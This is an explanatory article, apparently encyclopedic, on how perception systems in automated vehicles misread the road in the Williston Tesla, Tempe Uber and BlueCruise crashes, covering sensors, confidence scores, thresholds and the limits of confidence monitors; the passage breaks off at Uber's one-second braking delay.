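# Confident misperception in automated-driving crashes

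## How driving systems perceive the road and what their confidence scores mean

Driving automation is software that takes over some or all of the steering, braking and speed control of a road vehicle. It depends on a perception system, the sensors and software that detect, label and track whatever is around the vehicle. Since 2016, investigators in the United States have documented crashes in which the perception system misread the road and the vehicle carried on, often without braking or warning anyone. Near Williston, Florida, a Tesla drove under a trailer crossing the highway. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the street.

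These crashes raise the question of whether a false picture of the road produces some change inside the software that a second program could detect in time to slow the car or alert a driver. The answer depends a good deal on which part of the system failed. Much of the public evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. A separate agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates vehicles and can order recalls.

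### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, which count as driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Uber's test car belongs in this group, although a paid operator sat at the wheel to catch its mistakes. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on the Williston crash, quotes NHTSA's test for separating the two groups, which is whether the automation relies on the human driver while it is running.

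Under the SAE standard, a Level 2 system is expected to fail to recognise some events. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) discusses this point in relation to two BlueCruise crashes. A Level 2 car that drives straight at a hazard may therefore be working as specified, with the driver as the only fallback.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision, whether a person or the driving system is steering. On the Fords in the BlueCruise crashes, a driver could switch it off and still use BlueCruise, though neither driver had switched it off.

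### What the sensors measure

Camera images show shape, colour and texture, which software can use to read a traffic signal, follow a lane line or tell a van from a cyclist. A camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it, for instance from an object's apparent size or by comparing the views of two cameras set apart. Darkness and glare degrade the image that the software receives.

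Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure distance. It is especially good at measuring how fast an object is approaching or receding, but it is less reliable with stationary objects. Overpasses and bridge abutments also return echoes, and radar alone can easily mistake them for obstacles in the lane. For that reason, the NTSB notes, manufacturers may design their systems to delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected.

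Lidar measures distance with laser light, as radar does with radio waves. The sensor times how long a pulse takes to reflect off an object and return, then multiplies half that time by the speed of light to get the distance. A pulse returns from an object 100 metres away in about two-thirds of a microsecond. Many such pulses build up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light.

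The Uber car carried one lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The lidar reached a little over 100 metres and the radars up to 180, though only in a 20-degree beam at that range. The Tesla at Williston and the Fords relied on cameras and radar. Longer range gives a system more time to react. At 72 mph a car covers about 32 metres a second, so an object first detected at 100 metres is three seconds away.

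### From detection to braking

Driving systems turn raw sensor data into driving decisions through a chain of steps. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the Tempe investigation, describes how these steps worked in Uber's system.

The software first detected an object by combining, or "fusing", data from lidar, radar and cameras. It then tracked the object's successive positions to calculate its heading and speed, and labeled it a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or, if unknown, "other". It used the label to assign a likely goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be to continue along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's tracking history, or past positions, to predict several possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's motion plan to slow down or steer around the object, or to brake in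 an emergency.

Each step uses the output of the step before it, and in Uber's design the predicted path depended heavily on the object's label. When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A mistake about what an object was could thus become a mistake about where it was going, even if the sensors measured its position correctly throughout.

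### Scores and thresholds

A neural network usually does the labelling. This is a program that engineers train on large numbers of images or lidar scans in which people have already marked the cars, cyclists and other objects. For each region of the scene that might hold an object, the network produces one raw number per label. A standard formula turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for "car", 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for "pedestrian". The powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the scores are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding. The detector outputs "car" with a confidence score of 0.94.

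A score of 0.94 for "car" measures how strongly the region resembles the network's training examples of a car, relative to the other labels on the list. It is not the same as a 94% chance that the object is a car. The scores have to add up to one even when the object is unlike anything on the list, and a single label can still get nearly all of that total. Engineers can calibrate the scores by checking them against reality and adjusting them until about nine in ten of the detections scored around 0.9 are right. Calibration holds on average, over scenes like the ones they checked, and a crash scene may well be unlike them.

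A detector also produces many weak candidates, such as shadows, reflections and patches of road that slightly resemble objects. Designers therefore set a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards any candidate that scores lower. A lower threshold lets through more real objects but also more false detections, which can make a fast-moving car brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind.

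Later stages of the system apply similar thresholds, which are higher for more severe actions. On the Fords, emergency braking required the top value on a confidence scale from 0 to 5, while the forward collision warning, a chime and a visual alert, had no set minimum on that scale. The Tesla at Williston relied on agreement between sensors. If the camera detected an object in the car's path but the software could not classify it as a vehicle, emergency braking required the radar to have detected it too.

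A hypothetical example shows how this affects the use of confidence as a warning sign. Four real objects are ahead of a car whose detector has a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Real object | Detector's output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Car in the next lane | "car" | 0.96 |
| Horse-drawn cart | "van" | 0.93 |
| Ladder lying in the lane | nothing (a weak candidate fell below the threshold) | 0.30, discarded |
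| Overturned lorry across the road | nothing | none |

The rest of the software receives two objects, with an average score of 0.945. A confidence monitor, a program that raises an alarm when the perception model's confidence falls, would not go off if its threshold were set to an average of 0.7. The cart is mislabelled, but its score is almost as high as that of the correctly labelled car. The lorry has no score to lower the average, because the detector's output is the same as it would be for empty road. Had the detector found the lorry, the hardest object in the scene, and scored it 0.62, the average would have dropped to 0.84, so missing it made the system appear more confident.

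The ladder is a more hopeful case because the software briefly gave it a score of 0.30, which a monitor with access to candidates below the threshold could have used. Such a monitor would also have had to deal with all the shadows and reflections that score 0.30.

### Four ways to be wrong

The lorry is a missed object, meaning a real object that the system does not detect. Williston is the standard case, since the NTSB found no record that the Tesla's software had identified the truck. When a detector misses an object, any warning has to come from something other than its score, such as a second sensor that did detect the object.

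The cart is an example of misclassification. The system has found the object and may be measuring its distance well, but the label is wrong, and so is anything that later steps derive from it. At Tempe, Uber's software gave the woman with the bicycle several labels, but never labelled her a pedestrian. A misclassified object still has a confidence score, which may be high or low. Its label may also keep changing, which is a separate kind of evidence because software can detect the changes without using any score.

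In the ladder case, the software discarded a correct detection. A threshold can cause this, and so can an explicit rule. Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a detected vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it did this because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can be mistaken for stopped vehicles, and braking suddenly for one of them endangers surrounding traffic. A monitor that checks whether perception is accurate would not flag this problem, because the rule would keep the car from slowing even if perception were perfect.

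For an example of the last kind, suppose the detector correctly labels a cyclist with a score of 0.99, but the prediction software expects her to continue along her lane when she is about to turn across the car's path. The 0.99 is still justified, since it applies only to the label "cyclist" and not to her future path. Prediction software may assign its own probabilities to the paths it considers, but those are separate from the detector's score and can be wrong independently of it.

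A single crash can involve more than one of these errors. At Tempe, wrong labels led to wrong predictions, and a rule about objects labelled "other" made the problem worse. Identifying which error came first in each crash is still useful, because a monitor built to detect one kind can be useless against another.

### What a crash record can show about confidence

"Confident" can mean that the perception model assigned a high confidence score to a false output. It can also mean that the vehicle behaved as it would have on an empty road, holding its speed, giving no alert and logging no fault. Investigators can usually establish how the vehicle behaved, but the scores are much harder to obtain.

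After the Williston crash, Tesla gave the NTSB 53 recorded variables and text relating to 42 error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. Reading these records took Tesla's own software, so the investigators depended on the company to extract and explain them. The data showed that collision warning and emergency braking were switched on but did nothing. The NTSB published no confidence scores from the data, and the published evidence does not show whether the detector missed the truck entirely or detected it weakly and discarded it.

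The Tempe record is more detailed. It includes the NTSB's timeline, to tenths of a second, of each label and predicted path the software gave the pedestrian, but no scores for the labels. The NTSB also reported that the system logged no sensor or system failures during the trip. This is good evidence that the equipment was running, but little evidence of how doubtful the labels were, because the NTSB's examples of a fault are an operational error in a sensor and a problem with data recording, not a label that keeps changing.

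Of the NTSB's reports on Williston, Tempe and the two BlueCruise crashes, only the BlueCruise report includes the system's internal scores for what was on the road. In the Philadelphia crash of March 2024, a module in the Ford saved five readings a second for the final two seconds, including a 0-to-5 confidence value from the fused camera and radar data. The value was 0 in every reading before impact, first while the system was following a moving car 71 metres ahead (probably one that had just swerved out of the lane), then when the module recorded no vehicle, and still when the stopped car registered 0.4 seconds before the Ford hit it.

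The NTSB attributes the lack of braking at that last point to low confidence that the stopped car was a threat. That is plausible, but the scale is hard to interpret. The report's table labels the number a detection confidence level, while in the analysis the NTSB treats it as confidence in a threat. A zero for a car that has left the lane makes sense as a threat score but is odd as a detection score. On either reading, the number was no higher for a real hazard than for an apparently empty road. The system behaved confidently despite a score that indicated no confidence, holding about 71 mph until it struck the car. In the other BlueCruise crash, in San Antonio, the same type of module saved no data.

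Both Fords had a camera that tracked the driver's gaze, and they recorded some high confidence scores about the driver's attention, not about the road. In Philadelphia, the system rated the driver attentive with high confidence throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she was disengaged from driving, probably because of a phone held in her line of sight. In San Antonio, the system rated the driver attentive with medium to high confidence, although the driver had looked at the road for about one second of the last five. These ratings are the closest examples in the three investigations of a documented high score on a wrong conclusion.

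Ford saved all of this voluntarily. US rules on crash recorders do not require any data on how a driver assistance system was operating. In its 2026 report, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require, at a minimum, data on whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver, and any system faults. The list does not include perception scores, so even if NHTSA adopts it, investigators may still have to judge a system's confidence by how the car behaved.

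## The 2016 Tesla collision with a crossing trailer near Williston, Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. The road has two lanes each way, a wide grass median and junctions without traffic lights. A truck towing a 53-foot refrigerated trailer was travelling west when its driver turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The Tesla hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof. The car continued for about 277 metres, through two wire fences and into a utility pole. Its driver, a 40-year-old man, died. The truck driver was unhurt.

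The Tesla driver's last recorded action came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit. The NTSB found no braking, substantial change in steering or collision warning after that. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) gives second-by-second data for the last ten seconds, when the speed stayed between 73.9 and 74.1 mph and the steering wheel was never more than a degree from centre. For the final 95 seconds, the cruise control registered no vehicle ahead.

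Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime after six of those messages. These were the car's only warnings during the trip, and they depended on how long it had gone without detecting his hands on the wheel, so they did not alert him to the truck.

### How long the truck was in view

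Both agencies concluded that the driver had time to react, though their figures differ. Using road plans, the NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other at the Tesla's speed, because the crest of a gentle hill lies 345 metres west of the junction. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's defect investigation, gives "at least seven seconds".

In December 2016, NHTSA's crash investigators took a saloon car and a large truck to the site and marked what each driver could see from different points. The NTSB measured its figure from the first point with a clear line of sight, while NHTSA's investigators measured theirs from the point where the car's driver could see the whole truck and the junction.

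| Point in the approach | Distance from impact | Time at 74 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver begins to see a truck waiting in the median (NHTSA) | 441 m | 13.3 s |
| Calculated line of sight from the crest (NTSB) | 345 m | 10.4 s |
| Test driver sees the whole truck (NHTSA) | 292 m | 8.8 s |
| Whole truck and junction in view, rounded down (NHTSA) | 240 m | 7.25 s |
| Front of the truck reaches the Tesla's line of travel (rough estimate) | 65–100 m | 2–3 s |

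The last row is a rough estimate based on the two agencies' measurements; neither agency gave the figure itself. NHTSA's investigators calculated that the truck needed about 6.3 seconds to pull away from a stop in the median and reach the point of impact. The Tesla struck it about 14 metres behind the front of the tractor. From these figures, the front of the truck would have crossed the car's line of travel about two and a half seconds before the collision. If the truck rolled through at 10 to 15 mph without stopping, which its driver denied, the estimate is still between two and three seconds.

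So a human had at least seven seconds to notice a truck in the median and slow down in case it pulled out. Software that reacted only to things already in its own lane had far less time, but it did not need to stop the car. Only about 8 metres of trailer remained behind the point of impact, so the Tesla would probably have missed it by arriving one or two seconds later.

### What the car could recognise

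According to the engineering magazine Electronic Design, the car had one forward radar, made by Bosch, and one forward camera, a one-megapixel black-and-white unit behind the windscreen. A processor from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, interpreted the images. The radar had a specified range of 160 metres in ideal conditions, or 4.8 seconds of travel at the car's speed. NHTSA's crash investigators used a longer figure for the car's detection range, about 205 metres, which was still shorter than the distance the driver could see.

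The radar also checked itself for certain faults, such as misalignment, a failed control unit or out-of-range values, and reported them to Autopilot. These checks would not have flagged a fault if a working radar had detected an echo from the trailer and the software had then rejected it.

Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking were designed to keep the car from rear-ending another vehicle. The NTSB describes their targets as slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. According to NHTSA, this purpose shaped the sensing. Mobileye's processor classified objects using a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. A trailer crossing at nearly a right angle gets closer only because the car is moving, as does a road sign or a bridge.

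NHTSA also says that camera and radar must agree before any automatic braking, whereas the NTSB describes this rule as applying only to unclassified objects. Under such a rule, the car does not brake automatically if one sensor misses an object, even when the other detects it correctly.

Other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. In 2011, carmakers in a research project sponsored by NHTSA reported that no braking system they tried responded reliably to a vehicle crossing its path. The systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all. A crossing vehicle spends little time in the sensors' view, and the software has to predict whether it will still be in the way when the car arrives. Braking for every vehicle that might still be in the way would cause a great many false alarms. After Williston, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers whether this had changed,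 and none described a system designed to brake for crossing traffic in any car up to the 2016 model year.

NHTSA then tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing or turning across its path. These tests are the best evidence on the point because they do not depend on a company's description of its own product.

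NHTSA mentions in a footnote that the Tesla system was also meant to detect and avoid stationary objects in its path while the cruise control was on. A trailer that fills the lane is an obstacle whichever way it faces, but the NTSB found that the car had detected it neither as a moving hazard nor as a stationary object.

### White trailer, overhead sign or crossing traffic

Tesla gave its first explanation on 30 June 2016, in a blog post reproduced in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016). The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer "against a brightly lit sky". The same day, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted to explain the radar's failure, writing that radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot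 death*.

Mobileye responded that current emergency braking was designed for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing from the side. It expected to offer that ability from 2018. Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot in-house and that, since January 2016, the car would brake for anything that blocked the view of the road surface ahead if a consistent radar signal confirmed it. It said the trailer's high white side and a radar echo resembling that of an overhead sign had together prevented braking at Williston. Both statements appear in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*.

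These accounts conflict on whether anyone should have expected the car to brake. According to Mobileye's, nobody should have, while according to Tesla's, the braking could handle a trailer across the lane but failed because of how this one looked to the two sensors.

Four weeks later, Tesla's engineers told US Senate staff that they were weighing two theories, according to unnamed people quoted in CBS News' *AP Sources*. Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the camera had missed it and the computer had dismissed the radar signal as false. Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016) cites a source who said the company was still trying to understand the "system failure". Tesla's explanations of 30 June were therefore hypotheses, given before it had finished its analysis.

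Which theory is right affects whether the car could have detected its mistake. If both sensors missed the trailer, the software had no data to contradict its conclusion that the road was empty. If the radar did register the trailer, the echo was evidence of the mistake for as long as it lasted, and a monitor might in principle have used it.

The bright-sky theory has only partial support. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been following the truck said glare was not a problem, so glare probably didn't blind the camera. But Tesla's claim was about contrast, and a sunlit white surface can blend into a bright sky without glare.

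The slope of the road is harder to reconcile with the explanation that the trailer blended into the sky. The Tesla was coming down a grade of about 2 per cent. Assuming the camera was 1.3 metres above the road, it was higher than the trailer's roof until the car was within roughly 130 metres. Up to then, the trailer's background would have been road and countryside. At 80 metres, perhaps the top third of the trailer stood above the horizon, and less of it would have been against the sky if there were trees behind. This calculation is rough, and it can't be checked against images of the trailer because investigators never obtained any. The images they recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

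The overhead-sign theory is technically plausible, and Ford later gave the NTSB a similar reason for ignoring some stopped vehicles at high speed. But the data Tesla supplied did not indicate that the car had detected any object just before impact. This could mean that the radar missed the trailer, or that the software discarded the echo at an early stage and the car logged only the objects left after filtering. The published evidence does not show which happened, and the theory remains Tesla's own claim.

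Mobileye was also an interested party, because it had a product to defend and was ending its relationship with Tesla. By September its chairman, Amnon Shashua, was accusing Tesla of "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", as reported in Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). Mobileye had also admitted that it did not know whether Tesla had modified the system. Both agencies nonetheless adopted Mobileye's explanation, and NHTSA's track tests independently support it.

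The record supports a design limit that made detection of the trailer unlikely, but it does not establish what happened in this car's system. A camera system trained on the backs of vehicles may sometimes recognise the side of one. An unfamiliar shape, poor contrast and a discarded radar echo could all have contributed.

### The probable cause

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said the design of Autopilot contributed by letting him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Investigators could not determine what had distracted him. They found a laptop and a mount for it in the car, but no evidence that he was using either.

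That statement does not mention perception. The NTSB discusses the failure to warn or brake in a part of its report headed "Factors Not Affecting the Crash", and none of its 13 findings mentions the trailer's colour or the radar echo. It found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The board therefore had little reason to investigate why the sensors failed, since under Level 2 automation the driver is supposed to catch what they miss. This is a reasonable way to assign causes, but it leaves open whether the software could have detected its own error.

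NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, reasoning that the system had performed as designed and that crossing collisions were outside its expected abilities. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

The NTSB paid more attention to where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. The software did not enforce this restriction. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph, despite the junctions and driveways along it. Using its satellite positioning and commercial map data, the car could in principle have established, minutes before the crash, that it was on a road with crossing traffic, which it was not built to handle. That would have been a reason for caution even with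 no sign of a perception error.

The board recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla instead focused on the driver. Its September 2016 update shortened the time before a hands-off warning and locked drivers out of Autopilot if they ignored too many warnings. The update also made Autopilot rely more on radar. Drivers could still switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

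### Delray Beach and Warrenton

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was heading south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph. A truck and trailer came out of a farm driveway on the right, slowed for a stop sign without fully stopping, and began to cross at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof as it passed underneath, and coasted for another 512 metres, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The driver, a 50-year-old man, did not brake or steer away, and he died.

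He had switched on Autopilot only ten seconds earlier, according to Consumer Reports, so it controlled the car for about 300 metres. He was apparently not steering for the last eight seconds, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Levin, 2019, *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*). The driver at Williston had gone minutes at a time without touching the wheel, but here a hands-off timer had very little time to act.

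Tesla had since replaced Mobileye's processor with its own vision software, and the Model 3 carried eight cameras as well as a forward radar. The crash happened about 25 minutes before sunrise, so the difficulty of seeing a white trailer against a brightly lit sky cannot explain it.

The NTSB again gave the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the system as the probable cause. This time it also blamed Tesla for failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for not having developed a way to verify that manufacturers set such limits. The NTSB had made recommendations on both points after the Williston crash.

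In July 2023 a Tesla Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The crash was fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises a much wider review of Autopilot crashes, includes it as an example of a crash in which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in time to avoid it. Tesla had stopped fitting radar to the Model Y in North America in 2021, so the cause was not a radar mistaking the trailer for an overhead sign.

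Each explanation based on particular equipment or conditions therefore fails to account for at least one of the later crashes. The sky was not bright at Delray Beach, the Warrenton car had no radar, and neither car used Mobileye's processor. In all three crashes, a trailer was side-on across a fast road with junctions, the driver was not watching, and the system would operate there anyway. Replacing the sensors and software did not by itself remove the problem, which counts against Tesla's 2016 description of the Williston crash as a product of extremely rare circumstances.

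These crashes are not enough evidence to infer that a single perception fault persisted through three generations of hardware. NHTSA's account of Warrenton does not cover what the cameras detected, or whether the car warned its driver or slowed. Its remark that drivers reacted late or not at all "across all Tesla hardware versions" does not describe how the sensors performed. There is also no count of how often Autopilot braked correctly for a crossing trailer, because those encounters rarely leave a public record. Three deaths in seven years could result from a system that nearly always misses such trailers but usually has an attentive driver who intervenes, or from one that misses them only occasionally.

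## The 2018 Uber collision with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue in Tempe when a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph. She was 49 and died at the scene. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on the second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator at the wheel was unhurt.

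Unlike the Tesla at Williston, the Uber car detected the pedestrian before hitting her. Its radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres ahead, and the system tracked her until the collision. The NTSB reconstructed how the software interpreted her from logs and a playback of sensor data, both supplied by Uber. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules recorded the car's motion separately, and their figures matched Uber's, but Uber's data are the only source for how the software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path.

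### The last six seconds

In the NTSB's timeline, each label and predicted path applied until the next one replaced it. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, so "left lane" below means the other through lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Radar estimates her speed |
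| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
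| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path | Software plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
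| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car had begun to slow before the emergency because its route turned right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The software had planned this gradual slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact.

### How the software lost her direction of travel

Herzberg seems to have walked at a steady pace. According to the NTSB, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb when the car first detected her and had just entered the left lane 1.7 seconds later. Based on the road's dimensions, that lane began about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly 1.75 metres a second, a brisk pace. At that speed she would have reached the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software registered her in that lane. Projecting her path in a straight line would have shown, almost four seconds before the collision, that she was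 heading into the car's path.

Uber's software discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay still, and it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

The radar had already detected Herzberg when the lidar registered her as "other" 0.4 seconds later, 5.2 seconds before impact. The software treated her as a new object, so it had no past positions to calculate her speed from. For the next second it predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path, while she walked nearly two metres.

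At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software changed Herzberg's label to "vehicle" and discarded her tracking history, so it still predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, the label had held long enough for the software to apply a vehicle's usual goal. Herzberg had just stepped into the left lane, and the software predicted that she would travel up it, alongside the car. The label then switched back and forth for 1.1 seconds. After each switch, the software again predicted a stationary object, and whenever the label held for a moment, it again predicted travel up the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. The change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds set off the same sequence, and a tenth of a second later the software predicted that a cyclist would ride up the left lane.

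1.5 seconds before impact, she was at the edge of the car's lane and the software changed her label back to "other". It treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later, there was no room to pass. The software had labelled her a "bicycle" again, and because she was now in the car's lane, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, directly ahead of the car. It finally predicted a collision with a cyclist riding up the road, having never predicted that a person would walk across it.

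*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), an analysis of who was responsible for what in the crash, attributes the wrong predictions to the loss of path information at each relabelling. The timeline suggests that the lane-following goal mattered at least as much. Herzberg walked almost two metres sideways, nearly half the width of the lane, while the software labelled her a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. The software could use those positions but still predicted that she would ride straight on. The importance of the lane-following goal is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that path prediction drew on more factors than its table shows. If the inference is right, keeping the history through every change of label might not have corrected the predictions on its own.

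The software also responded differently the two times it reclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle. The first time, it predicted that the object would stay still, but the second time, 1.2 seconds before impact, it immediately assigned the object a goal. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

A simpler explanation of the crash has spread widely. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". As recently as 2026, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* quoted an account in which the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

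The NTSB's final report describes a narrower limit. The software could detect and identify pedestrians, but it did not assign an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, to those away from a crosswalk. It might still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. The software could therefore label a person in the middle of a block correctly and even predict their path, but it did neither for Herzberg.

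The mistake probably comes from the NTSB's own wording. In its technical document on the software, released two weeks before the final report, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats the sentence with small changes. Read literally, it supports the press version. But the sentence in the technical document also mentions the failure to predict her "goal as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist", so the board seems to have conflated the label with the goal. The final report separates the two problems in both its description of the design and its later analysis. Uber's fix also fits the narrower reading, since the company added a new goal for pedestrians and not a new label.

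That does not explain why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Part of the difficulty may have been that someone walking beside a bicycle is shaped partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. The published record also does not rule out that her position on the road influenced the classification.

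The distinction affects what could have saved her. If the software had been unable to recognise any pedestrian there, steadier labelling would not have helped. According to the NTSB's fuller account, a "pedestrian" label that lasted about a second could have let the software predict her path from her speed.

### Changing labels and a clean fault log

A sensor error or similar fault could make the system hand control back to the operator, but a change in an object's label did not count as a fault. The system therefore logged no faults, and the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, stated that everything had been operating normally.

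The car could alert its operator when the automated system was disengaging. It did so about 19 minutes before the crash, on the same drive, and she took control three seconds later. The NTSB does not give the reason for that alert, and it describes nothing in the design that would have triggered one when the system had trouble labeling an object.

The car behaved confidently in the sense that, for about four seconds after detecting Herzberg, it drove as if she would never be in its way. The NTSB published no confidence scores, so it is unknown whether the perception model was also confident in its labels. Stanford CIS's *Uber sets safety review; media report says software cited in fatal crash* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, who suggested in 2018 that the software might have given a low probability to the object being human. The timeline released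 later is consistent with this, since the software never labelled her a pedestrian, but it does not show how strongly the software favoured the labels it chose.

Each of those labels may have scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, in which case a confidence monitor could have detected the low scores. But the system may instead have given a high score first to "vehicle" and then to "bicycle" as the lidar's view of her changed between scans. Each label would then have looked reliable on its own, and a confidence monitor would not have flagged any of them.

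Even without the scores, the output contained evidence of error. Within two seconds, the software had labelled the same object a vehicle, something unidentified and a bicycle. The object could not be both a vehicle and a bicycle, so a program could have detected that at least one label was wrong without knowing which. The pedestrian's position was also evidence, because whenever the software predicted that she would stay still, later scans showed her further across the road.

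Uber's design may have made this evidence hard to use. The NTSB writes that the system perceived Herzberg as a new object each time its label for her changed. A monitor that relied on that output would have found a series of short-lived objects, each with a single steady label. To detect that the labels conflicted, the monitor would have needed a record linking these objects. Such a record was feasible, because the system tracked her continuously and Uber's later software kept an object's past positions when its label changed.

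In the Tempe crash, the changing labels were therefore evidence of doubt that the system did not use, whatever the scores were. How useful that evidence would have been depends on how often the labels of harmless objects changed in the same way, which the NTSB did not publish. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the company could probably have found out. If the labels of bushes and signposts changed just as often, an alarm for every change would have been useless. Limiting the alarm to objects in the roadway ahead would have reduced the number of false alarms. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the crash to motivate similar formal rules, which require an object's label to stay consistent over time.

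### The one-second delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay and called it "action suppression".

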